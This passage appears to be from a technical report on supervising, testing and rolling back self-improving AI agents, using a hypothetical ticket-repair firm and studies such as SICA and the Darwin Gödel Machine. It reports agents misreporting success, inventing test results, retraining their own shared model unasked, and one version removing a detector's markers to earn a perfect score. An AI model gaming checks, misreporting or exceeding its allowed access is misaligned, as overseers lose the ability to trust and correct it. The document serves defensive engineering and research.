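| Prime looked for the Lab's work before the Supervisor had copied it | Try three times, two seconds apart |
| Prime's unsaved edits stopped it from loading the Lab's version of the same file | Set the edits aside during the test |
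| Each Lab added the same line to a settings file, and the clutter confused the reviewing model | Check whether the line is already there |
| An ignore rule dropped the Lab's task description from the history | Stop ignoring that file |
| The reviewing model rejected a valid change because of harmless traces of the Lab's environment | Tell the reviewer to disregard them |
| When a Lab ran out of time, the Supervisor stopped it without copying its work | Copy the work after every outcome |

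All six faults were in the machinery around the edits, not the edits themselves. Several arose only when two parts of the system acted at the same time or changed the same file, and testing the parts separately rarely reproduces these conditions. A supervisor therefore needs its own trials, in which a real model does real work.

Loom failed sixteen times before it promoted an edit of this kind, though some attempts failed because the model was too weak or the account had run out of credit. The successful edit took 56 seconds and made two private functions accessible to tests, then added the tests. *CAMBRIAN* (lispmeister, 2026) reports that a successor system later rolled back a failed new version without help.

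These are one developer's accounts of a small project, but they show a weakness in the design. Prime controls which versions are promoted, and the edits change Prime itself, so an edit could weaken the gate. lispmeister acknowledges this and proposes a set of tests that the agent cannot modify. Until Loom has these tests, its Supervisor can contain a Lab that crashes but cannot stop Prime from promoting a bad version.

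### SICA: a model as overseer

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, use a language model as an overseer to monitor their agent, SICA. Every 30 seconds, or when something important happens, the overseer receives a summary of the run, including which agents have called which others, what they wrote and which tools they used. It judges whether the agent is making progress, repeating itself or straying from its task. It also decides when to check again and leaves notes for its next check.

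The overseer can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel its work. The overseer's instructions require it to give at least one warning before cancelling, because a replacement often has to start from scratch. In one example, an agent kept failing to install a program and ignored a warning. The overseer cancelled it and advised the agent that had assigned the work to try again with clearer instructions. If SICA tries out new tools inside its own running program while editing itself, the overseer must intervene at once and tell it to start a separate copy for the test.

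SICA's scores improved over its rounds of self-editing, but Robeyns and colleagues did not measure how many faults the overseer caught. A simpler timeout backed up the overseer by cancelling any benchmark task after 300 seconds, which is enough time for about ten of the overseer's regular checks.

SICA's overseer has two structural weaknesses as a supervisor. It runs as a thread inside the agent's program, so a crash of that program stops both. It is also part of the code that SICA may edit. Robeyns and colleagues suggest that the overseer could use a different model from the agent's, which would help with shared blind spots but not with either weakness.

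### What fixed programs and models can detect

A fixed program is best at comparing measurements with limits. It can detect that a process has ended, that spending has passed a cap, or that the agent has made the same call three times. These checks are fast enough to run at every step. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per run, while the agent's model took 3.6 seconds.

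A fixed program can also catch mistakes that look reasonable to a model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that joins two tables incorrectly by pairing every row of one with every row of the other. The result is a valid table with plausible column names, so a model may see nothing wrong. A rule about the number of rows catches the error immediately.

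Fixed rules work only if engineers foresee what to measure. *Cadence* (2026), which reviews monitoring methods for coding agents, notes that rules about patterns of actions are fast and precise but need adjusting for each agent, because agents have different actions. This is a particular problem for an agent that edits itself. If it replaces its search tool, a rule about repeated calls to the old tool no longer applies. Rules about processes, money and protected files last longer because the core controls those things.

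A rule can also react to the wrong signal. The 7-microsecond monitor withheld an answer when it detected trouble such as failed tool calls. In one comparison it withheld 186 answers, but an unmonitored run got only 100 of those tasks wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Agents often recover from a failed call, so a supervisor should not stop a version at the first error.

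A model overseer can compare the agent's work with what the user asked for. In a demonstration of Wactorz, a user asked for a counter that would divide by zero when it reached ten, to show that the system could recover. The counter crashed as requested, and a model fixed it by removing the division. The heartbeats and error counts then looked normal, although the agent no longer did what the user had asked. An overseer would have to read both the request and the code to detect this.

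However, models are not yet dependable at this kind of monitoring. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success when they have failed. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a run with this problem as more suspicious than a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On a set of customer-service tasks, no model judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. Small classifiers trained on similar runs reached 0.83 and were about 3,300 times faster. But such a classifier might become less accurate whenever an agent's edits to itself change how it writes its reports.

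Models also struggle to identify what has gone wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, introduced ten types of fault into agents' runs and gave models the records. The best model named the right type 24.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Bypassed safety checks were among the hardest to recognise. A supervisor can fall back without a diagnosis, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model alone.

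The ticket-repair firm should therefore use a fixed program as its supervisor, with a model as an additional source of alarms. The fixed program keeps working if the model's provider has an outage. It can also check some of the agent's claims directly, for example by running the tests when the agent reports that it has repaired a ticket.

### Testing the supervisor with deliberate faults

A supervisor may run for months without having to act, so an engineer can't tell from its inactivity whether it works. Netflix addressed the same problem by deliberately causing failures in its live systems. This practice is now called chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. After its outage, CrowdStrike promised in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) to test rollback and inject faults. The ticket-repair firm could test its supervisor by injecting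 five faults, using test tickets and the stand-in mail server.

| Fault | How engineers cause it | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | End the agent's process halfway through a ticket | Restart it, then fall back on the third crash |
| Hang | Add a tool that never returns, while heartbeats continue | Stop the process when the step limit expires |
| Runaway spending | Make the agent call its model in an endless loop | Stop it at the cap |
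| Worse results | Trim the test output, as version 4 did | End the trial and return to the old version |
| Forbidden write | Add a tool that tries to save a file in the protected core | Confirm that the core refused, and stop the version |

For each test, the engineers record whether the supervisor detected the fault and how long it took to get the old version working on tickets again. This recovery time depends largely on the time limits. In MOSS, if a new version never becomes healthy, the supervisor waits the full 90 seconds before it starts restoring the old one.

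The engineers also have to confirm that each fault occurred. Zhang, Li and colleagues delayed messages between agents by 15 seconds, but other variations in timing often hid the delay, and some delayed steps took less time than in the normal run. Counting such a case as a miss would understate how well the supervisor detects faults. Some tests should contain no fault, so that the engineers can count false alarms.

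Detection rates should be reported separately for each type of fault, because a supervisor could detect every crash and miss every bad repair, and an average would not show this. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests ordinary errors separately from plausible but wrong outputs, because those outputs raise no error message.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the supervisor detects all of 30 deliberate faults. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

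$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

Even if the supervisor caught all 30 faults in testing, it could still miss almost one fault in ten. If the tests covered five types of fault, with six tests each, it could miss up to 39% of the faults of any one type. The tests must also vary, because ending the same process at the same moment 30 times is closer to running one test than 30.

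To bring the limit below 1%, the supervisor would have to detect 299 faults without a miss. That is feasible for crashes, because each takes seconds to cause and the tests can run automatically overnight. For faults that make the agent's results worse, each test needs a whole trial's worth of tickets, so the firm will have the least evidence about the faults that are hardest to detect.

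## Rolling back and what it cannot restore

If a new version crashes or fails its trial, the supervisor can return to the old one within minutes. But some faults take weeks to show, and by then the agent has built more versions on top of the faulty one.

Suppose version 7 of the ticket-repair agent changed the tool that runs the booking software's tests. A full run took eight minutes, mostly because the time-zone conversion tests were slow, so the agent made the tool skip them. Few tickets involve time zones, and version 7 passed its gate and its trial. Eighteen working days after that trial began, as version 12 enters full service, customers start to complain of bookings at the wrong hour. By then versions 7 to 12 have handled 630 tickets. In 24 of them, the agent changed time-zone code without running the tests for it.

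The agent made five more edits in the meantime, and two of them depend on the faulty one.

| Version | Edit | Link to version 7's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A tool that finds duplicate tickets | None |
| 9 | A clearer email template | None |
| 10 | A store of test results, so that the agent need not repeat a run | The stored passes come from the shortened tests |
| 11 | A faster code search | None |
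| 12 | A limit of three minutes on each test run, instead of ten | A full run takes eight minutes |

### The procedure

1. **Stop the agent.** The supervisor ends version 12 and every process it started, including scheduled jobs. New tickets wait in the queue.
2. **Preserve the records.** The engineers copy the logs, the notes, the working files and version 12 itself, because restoring older copies may overwrite them. Exo's append-only history does part of this automatically.
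3. **Find the edit that caused the fault.** The latest edit is the obvious suspect, but here the fault is five versions older.
4. **Choose the version to restore.** The engineers weigh how soon they need a working agent against how many later improvements they want to keep.
5. **Restore every affected layer.** The layers are the code and prompts, the memory, the working files and the model. External effects need separate treatment, because no stored copy includes them.
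6. **Rerun the checks.** The restored parts may never have run together, so the engineers test the result as they would a new version.
7. **Block the bad edit from returning.** Otherwise the agent may write it again.

The engineers should also remove versions 7 to 12 from the supervisor's list of known good versions before they let it restart anything. The list shows version 11 as the most recent good version, so if version 12 crashed during the investigation, the supervisor would start version 11, which has the same fault.

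### Finding the faulty edit

The engineers can take one of the 24 tickets and run stored versions of the agent on it. Version 1 runs the time-zone tests and version 12 skips them, so one of the eleven edits in between must be responsible. The engineers then repeatedly test the version halfway between the latest clean one and the earliest faulty one, which removes about half of the remaining candidates each time. Version 6 turns out clean, and versions 9 and 7 turn out faulty, so the fault came from the edit that produced version 7. Finding it takes three runs, and a search through eleven edits never takes more than four.

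Many faults in agents appear only some of the time. A version that shows a fault in half of its runs has about a 3% chance of passing five runs in a row. Repeating the runs is worthwhile because one wrong result sends the search to the wrong half of the versions.

Each version also has to run with the notes it had at the time. If version 6 reads today's notes, it may skip the tests because a later version advised it to. The engineers would then wrongly count version 6 as faulty and blame an earlier edit.

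### What an event log adds

A detailed log can shorten the search. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that treats the log as the primary record and computes the agent's current state from it. The log stores each event's identifier, type, contents, timestamp and the component that produced it, along with a pointer to the event that caused it, if there is one. Changes to the agent's rules are also logged as events. An engineer could therefore start from a bad repair and follow the pointers back to the test run and the rules in force at the time.

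ActiveGraph rebuilds an earlier state by processing the log again from the beginning. A model might answer the same prompt differently the second time, so the system stores each response under a fingerprint of the request and reuses it. A strict mode compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference.

An engineer can also branch a run at any event. If a run has 200 steps and the engineer changes a setting at step 150, the system takes the earlier steps from the log and runs only the later ones. The ticket-repair firm could use this to compare the same ticket with and without version 7's edit. After the branch point, however, the agent makes new requests that have no stored responses, so its tools actually run and the firm would need its stand-in mail server again.

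Nakajima proposed branching as a way to evaluate self-edits but did not test it on a self-improving agent. ActiveGraph has no checkpoints yet, so it must process a log of a million events in full. Checkpoints and logs work well together, since a checkpoint allows a fast restore and a log shows how the agent reached that state.

### Three ways back

Returning to version 6 is the quickest option. Its parts have worked together before, so the engineers can have it running the same morning. It once failed to launch, but only because of the damaged start script, which now belongs in the protected core. The firm loses the useful edits in versions 8, 9 and 11, at least for a while.

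The engineers could instead keep version 12 and remove only the bad edit. This seems to preserve the most, but it creates a combination that nobody has run. The full tests would take eight minutes again, and version 12's limit would stop them after three, so every test run would fail. Removing a single edit makes sense when nothing else relied on it, as with one false line in the notes. Even then, the result needs to pass the gate and a trial.

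The slowest method is to start from version 6 and add the later edits one at a time. Versions 8, 9 and 11 contributed edits that should still work. Version 10's store can return if it starts empty, and version 12's time limit should stay out. Every addition goes through the gate, which, with 100 tickets per version, wrongly rejects about 34% of edits that change nothing. The chance that three such edits all pass is

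$$0.66^3 \approx 0.29$$

The engineers can improve these odds by also counting each edit's original test results, since none of the three edits depends on version 7. They can then test the rebuilt version in one three-day trial instead of running one for each edit.

For the ticket-repair firm, the best plan is to return to version 6 at once and rebuild afterwards. The agent is useful again within hours, and nobody has to judge the later edits in a hurry. But the firm can do this only if it has kept version 6. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. A busy agent could reach that limit long before a customer notices a fault that takes weeks to appear. A firm should therefore keep checkpoints for as long as its slowest complaints take to arrive, rather than keep a fixed number of them.

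### Knight Capital

An old version can also be dangerous if the situation has changed since it last ran. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital introduced new code for handling small investors' orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the company (2013), a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg, a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the marker still switched it on. Power Peg kept sending orders after it should have stopped, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg.

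While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so Power Peg started on those servers as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

The staff restored the code on the seven servers but not the orders it received. They also acted before they knew which server was at fault and while the system was still trading, which is why stopping comes first in the procedure. The ticket-repair firm faces a similar but smaller risk. If the booking software's test command has changed since version 6 last ran, version 6 may call the old command and misread the result. The engineers should therefore test version 6 on this week's tickets as well as old ones.

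### What a checkpoint leaves out

Code and prompts are the easiest layer to restore, because they are text files and each version already has a stored copy. Most checkpoints leave out something else the agent needs. Wu and colleagues studied five systems that run agents and can restore earlier states. They ran 347 tasks on each, restored a random checkpoint from every run and looked for mismatches that could alter the task's outcome.

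| System | What a checkpoint restores | Runs where omitted state no longer matched | Runs where restored parts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, results and pending steps | 86% | 0% |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | 95% | 0% |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of conversation | 73% | 69% |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both | 82% | 72% |
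| E2B | Everything in the sandbox, including running programs | 0% | 0% |

These percentages measure how often a restore left the agent in an inconsistent state, not how often the restore caused harm. They can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems save checkpoints at different moments. They do support copying the whole sandbox at once, as E2B does, though an E2B snapshot still omits anything the agent keeps outside the sandbox, which may include its conversation history.

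A mismatch between restored files and retained records can invalidate a check without any visible error. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent repairs an insecure file, tests it and records that the tests passed. A restore then brings back the unrepaired file but keeps the test record. The agent may submit the insecure file because its records show that the work is done.

Exo can restore the agent's code, its stored data and its sandbox separately, which helps if, for example, a new tool is faulty but the half-finished files are fine. But Krentsel and colleagues note that what a sandbox snapshot captures depends on the provider. Docker's image snapshots, for example, omit the memory of running programs and any source code that the sandbox reads from the host computer. The engineers also have to choose copies that belong together. The ticket-repair firm should store with each version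 a short list of the model, its settings, and the exact copies of the code, notes and working files that the version ran with.

### Memories that bring the fault back

The restored version 6 has its original test tool, which can run either the full tests or a named group. But versions 7 to 12 wrote in the notes that time-zone repairs need only the short tests. If version 6 reads that note, it will run only those tests and repeat the fault, even though its code is sound.

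Deleting that sentence may not be enough. According to another note, a test run of more than two minutes has probably hung. That was good advice while the tool skipped the slow tests, but version 6 would follow it and stop the full run before it finished. Searching the notes for "time zone" would not find this note.

Since each new version starts with its own copy of the notes, the engineers can restore the copy from just before version 7, but they would lose almost four weeks of lessons, most of them harmless. If every note is labeled with the number of the version that wrote it, they can instead set aside the notes from versions 7 to 12 and return the useful ones after checking them. Notes about customers' preferences can go back quickly, while notes about testing should get a trial run first.

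This works less well if the agent rewrites its notes. Version 9 might have merged ten old notes and two new ones into one summary, and nobody could tell from the summary's version number which sentences came from which notes. The core should therefore keep the earlier text of every note and record which notes the agent read when it wrote a new one.

Older notes can also mislead. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in agents' saved states whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, such as "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). If version 6 wrote that the current release has a broken login page, the note may have been true then but false by the time the engineers restore it. Using dates and release numbers instead avoids this problem.

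Working files can preserve the fault in the same way. Version 10's store records passes for repairs that were never run against the time-zone tests. If the engineers bring back the store with its contents, the agent will find those passes and skip testing the repairs, even with the full tests restored.

### When the agent has changed its model

Restoring the scaffolding does not restore the model. If another company hosts the model, the ticket-repair firm has no copy of the weights and can record only the model's name and settings. If the provider has changed or withdrawn that model since version 6 last ran, the engineers have to run version 6 with a different model, and version 6's old test results no longer apply.

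A firm that hosts an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download, can keep its own copy, but the agent might also change the weights. The AI security company Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which one model ran both a coding agent and the application it maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language and at first got none of the held-out queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to fix the system. The instruction did not mention training or replacing the model.

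The agent trained the shared model further and put the new model into service, so the application and every later instance of the agent used it. More capable models proposed this solution even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement. Models were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's own code.

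Irregular gave the agent the weights, the training tools and the means to deploy a new model. The agent could not have replaced the model without these, and a firm that uses a hosted model usually does not supply them. But if a firm does supply them, an agent asked to do ordinary maintenance may retrain the model.

In such a system, rolling back the scaffolding would leave the new model in place. In one demonstration, Irregular found that the new model had picked up sensitive data during training and could repeat it without any way to look it up. In another, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service that used the shared model. Restoring the agent's prompts would have undone neither change, and deleting the sensitive file would not have removed its contents from the weights.

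*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model edited its own weights. A firm that hosts its model should therefore keep the approved weights where the agent cannot write to them, and store their fingerprint with each version. The supervisor can then compare fingerprints before it starts any version and refuse to run an unapproved model. If the firm wants to allow retraining, the new weights need a separate approval check, because an engineer cannot review them by reading them like a code change.

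### Compensating for external effects

All 24 time-zone repairs are live in the booking software, and the agent has told 24 customers that their fault is fixed. Restoring version 6 changes none of this. The engineers need compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the effects of earlier ones. For example, a refund compensates for a mistaken payment, and a correction for a wrong email. Neither erases the original action, and some actions, such as sending private information to a stranger, have no adequate compensation.

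The engineers first find out which actions did harm by running the skipped tests on all 24 repairs. If five fail, they reverse those five, reopen the tickets and write to the five customers. Writing to all 24 would alarm 19 people whose bookings are fine. If a later repair builds on one of those five, the engineers have to reverse the later one first or rewrite it.

Compensating for an action is much easier if the firm plans how to do it before the agent starts work. For each kind of action the agent can take, the engineers write down how to compensate for it and what information that requires, such as the identifier of an email or payment. The core saves this information when the action happens. If there is no good way to compensate for an action, the agent should need a person's approval before taking it.

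### Repeated and altered actions after a restore

A restored agent may also repeat an external action because the rollback erased its record of that action. Ordinary software guards against such repeats by attaching a unique reference to each request. If a payment request arrives twice with the same reference, for example, the bank pays only once. This defence fails if the restored agent writes the request again with a new reference.

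*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated bank. An agent made a transfer, a later step failed, and the system restored a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent paid twice in all ten trials, but never in ten trials without a restore. The experiment used only one model and deliberately timed the failure for the worst possible moment, so ordinary restores will cause duplicates less often. But the paper also collects reports of repeated tool calls or similar faults from 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent again and customers charged twice.

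A restored agent may also act differently than it did before. When Wu and colleagues restored a checkpoint and repeated the later steps three times, in 68% of runs the outcome differed in a way that mattered to the task. In the ticket-repair case, a customer might receive two contradictory emails.

Recording each action more promptly does not solve the problem, because a crash can still fall between the action and the record. After such a crash, an agent that acts first repeats the action, and one that records first skips an action it never took. Wu and colleagues forced a failure between the two steps in 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first.

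Zheng and colleagues propose a program that stands between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a small model compares each new request with the log. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, the program returns the old response without repeating the action. If the purpose differs, the program blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. The researchers have not built this system, and the small model could misjudge a request.

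For a narrow job such as ticket repair, a fixed rule would be more dependable. The core can create the reference itself from the ticket number and the kind of action, such as "ticket 5120, correction email", and save it before the first attempt. The reference stays the same however the agent words the email. After a crash, the core checks the mail server for a sent message with that reference and sends the email only if there isn't one. The engineers' own compensating emails should go through the same check.

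A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. If a manager approved one deletion, the agent could then use the same approval to attempt another. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the service checked only that it was genuine. The service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, warns that a rollback can also bring back a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any form of rollback, so few designers have had to deal with this. The risk follows from Shah and Kathrotia's otherwise sensible rule that a new version never has wider access than its parent, because returning to an older version can then only preserve or widen access. The core should therefore apply the current permissions and never restore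 old ones. It should also give version 6 the current list of open tickets, not the list from its checkpoint.

### Keeping the bad edit out

On its first night after the rollback, version 6 will read the records and find that the time-zone tests take up most of its testing time. It may well decide to skip them again. If the gate blocks only an exact copy of the old edit, it will probably miss the new one, because the model is unlikely to write the same lines twice.

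It is better for the gate to check for the fault itself. The engineers can save one of the five failed repairs and require every new version to reject it. They can also move the final test run into the core, so that no ticket closes until the core has run every test. The agent could then use shorter tests while it works. Making the time-zone tests faster would also remove the agent's reason for skipping them. Even then, the saved case should stay in the gate, because a habit can survive later improvements to the agent.

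## What self-improvement experiments show: broken edits caught, gamed scores missed

Several research groups have let agents edit themselves many times in a row and published how each version scored. Their systems contain most of the parts described so far: a check on each new version, a store of old ones and a rule for restoring them. The experiments ran in sandboxes without customers, so they reveal little about external effects. But they show how often edits break an agent, how well the system recovers, and how it can reward an edit that should have failed.

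### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive that works as rollback

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for a practical agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test, so their coding agent makes an edit first and then measures the result on programming tasks. One round has five steps:

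1. The system picks a parent from its archive of versions. At the start, the archive holds a single agent that can only run commands and edit files.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks. If its code does not run, or it can no longer edit files, the system discards it.
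5. A working child joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. Promising children attempt more tasks, so that their scores are more reliable.

The chance of picking a version as a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the version's score as a fraction and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. A childless version that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047. After ten working children, the better version's weight falls to 0.045, so the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to be picked. Versions that have produced many children thus give way to neglected ones, and every version short of a perfect score keeps some chance.

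This archive serves as rollback. An edit never overwrites its parent, so the system can always abandon a bad child by picking another version next time. Restoring a version is much easier here than at the ticket-repair firm because each task starts in a fresh sandbox, the versions share no notes file, and no emails are sent.

In the main run of 80 edits, only 51.3% of the children could still edit code, so the discard rule had about 39 broken ones to remove. If the ticket-repair agent broke itself this often and had no gate, the firm would find it broken about every second morning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote these edits, and newer models probably break themselves less often. Still, it is reassuring that such a simple check let the system keep improving when half its edits failed.

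The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. For this comparison, they measured Polyglot scores on 50 tasks instead of the full benchmark.

| How the system edits | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Children that can still edit code |
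|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always edits the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The second row is the best evidence here for keeping old versions. This variant also discarded children that could not edit code, yet it barely improved on the starting agent. A child can pass that check and still be a poor programmer, and without an archive every later edit has to start from that child. The SWE-bench figures come from one run of each variant, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a 27-point difference is unlikely to be luck.

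The Polyglot results also show how selection inflates scores. The best version scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in selecting it but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench version scored below their own parents, so a gate that rejected every drop in score would have ended that line early. The ticket-repair firm cannot give customers a weaker agent in the hope that its descendants will be better, but it can store weaker versions and let the agent develop them overnight. Only a version that passes the gate would then receive tickets.

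### SICA's dips, and what later systems reached

SICA, the coding agent with a language model as its overseer, keeps an archive too. The best version so far makes the next edit. Benchmark scores count for half of that ranking, and cost and speed for a quarter each. Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 edits, and the 16 versions scored 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

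The score rose from 17% to 53%, but eight of the 15 new versions scored lower than the one before. The largest drop, from 44% to 27%, came immediately before the best result. With only 50 tasks, that drop is a little under two standard errors, so luck may explain part of it.

A bad edit in SICA wastes time and money, but the next edit does not have to build on it because the archive makes earlier code easy to restore. The whole run cost about $7,000, or roughly $470 per edit. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that poor edits still had a lasting effect. The agent's early ideas influenced its later ones through the archive's records, so a weak first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, led to more variations on the same theme.

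SICA can also get stuck. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, reran it with newer models and planned 800 task evaluations. After 360, its attempts to edit itself repeatedly exceeded the model's context limit, and the run made no further progress. This is probably because SICA always gives the editing job to its best version, even if that version can no longer finish an edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents partly at random, so it would eventually try another one. For the ticket-repair firm, the lesson is to limit how many edits in a row can fail before a different version takes over.

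These 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The Huxley-Gödel Machine later improved from 53.2% to 61.4% on the full SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 75.6% with GPT-5.4, but its starting agent already scored 75.2% with only a tool for running commands. The Darwin Gödel Machine's equally simple starting agent had scored 20.0%. Most of the progress between these experiments therefore seems to come from better models, not from self-editing.

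### A version's own score says little about its descendants

Both SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine favour high-scoring versions as parents, on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming tasks will also write better edits. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing each version's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 across the two systems and two benchmarks. Even at 0.44, a version's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

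The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges a version by its whole lineage, meaning the version and all its descendants. If they have passed $s$ task attempts between them and failed $f$, the estimate is

$$\frac{s}{s+f}$$

Suppose version A passes 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children pass 2 and 1, so its lineage has passed 9 of 30 attempts, or 30%. Version B passes 4, but its children pass 6 and 7, so its lineage has passed 17 of 30, or 57%. A system that chooses parents by their individual scores would favour A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which compares lineages, would favour B.

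The lineage estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues calculated the estimate without the branch containing that descendant. In the comparison of final scores, each system started from the same agent and had a limit of 800 evaluations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best version solved 34 of 60 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, and SICA's solved 30, though SICA got stuck after fewer than half of its evaluations. These differences are too small to rank the systems, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

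The experiment was about which version to edit next, but it also bears on which version to restore after a fault. If the restored version will only repair tickets, a firm should choose it by its test results. If it will also write the next edits, the firm should look at how that version's earlier edits turned out. Version 6 of the ticket-repair agent, for example, repaired tickets well but wrote the edit that skipped the time-zone tests.

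The firm would struggle to use lineage scores, however, because its versions form a single line. Version 6's descendants are also version 5's descendants, so the two versions' scores would be nearly the same. It would be simpler to have version 6 handle the tickets and a version with a better editing record draft the next edit, which the gate would test like any other.

Wang and colleagues also describe the Success-Story Algorithm from the 1990s. At regular checkpoints, it undoes recent self-modifications that have not led to a higher long-term rate of reward. Rollback is therefore the default, and an edit stays only if it keeps passing this check. But the method depends on what the reward measures. It would probably have kept the edit that skipped the time-zone tests, because faster test runs looked like an improvement until customers complained.

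### How well an agent predicts the effects of its edits

An agent that could predict which tasks an edit would break could choose its own protected cases. Lin and colleagues measured this ability over ten rounds of edits. Their agent stores its prompts, tools, memory and other components as separate files. It cannot change the test program, the logs or the model's settings. With every edit, it must list the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break. After the next round of tests, the system compares these predictions with the results and undoes failed edits file by file.

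Precision is the share of the agent's predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes that it predicted.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edit will break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted about half of the improvements but only one in nine of the regressions. This would make sense if it chose each edit to solve a problem it had just studied and thought less about the edit's other effects. Some of the apparent regressions were probably due to unpredictable luck, since each task ran only twice per round. But luck also affected the improvements, which the agent predicted far better.

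A firm should therefore take most of its protected cases from a random sample or an engineer's list. The tasks the agent names are also worth including, because its warnings are about twice as good as random guesses.

If the ticket-repair firm undid edits only after the next round, customers would be exposed to every bad edit for a day. The prediction and the comparison would therefore have to happen at the gate, before an edit goes live.

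The edits raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, measured on the same 89 tasks that had guided them. On SWE-bench Verified, the edited agent solved just two more of the 500 tasks than the original, though it used 12% fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues also added components from the final version to the original agent one at a time. The new memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete version gained only 7.3. With 89 tasks, differences of two or three points may be noise. Still, judging an edit only by how it performs alone can mislead, since several components pushed the agent towards the same final checks and wasted steps on repeats.

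### A perfect score with the evidence removed

The checks in these systems work well when an edit lowers the agent's test scores, but fail when an edit only makes the agent look better. In the clearest example, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce invented tool results. When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

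The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2 on three tasks for avoiding invented results and using real tools throughout. Their detector relied on special markers in the agent's log. Version 96 reached 1.67 with genuine improvements, such as removing invented results from the model's text. Version 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had removed the markers the detector needed, despite instructions not to change them, instead of solving the problem.

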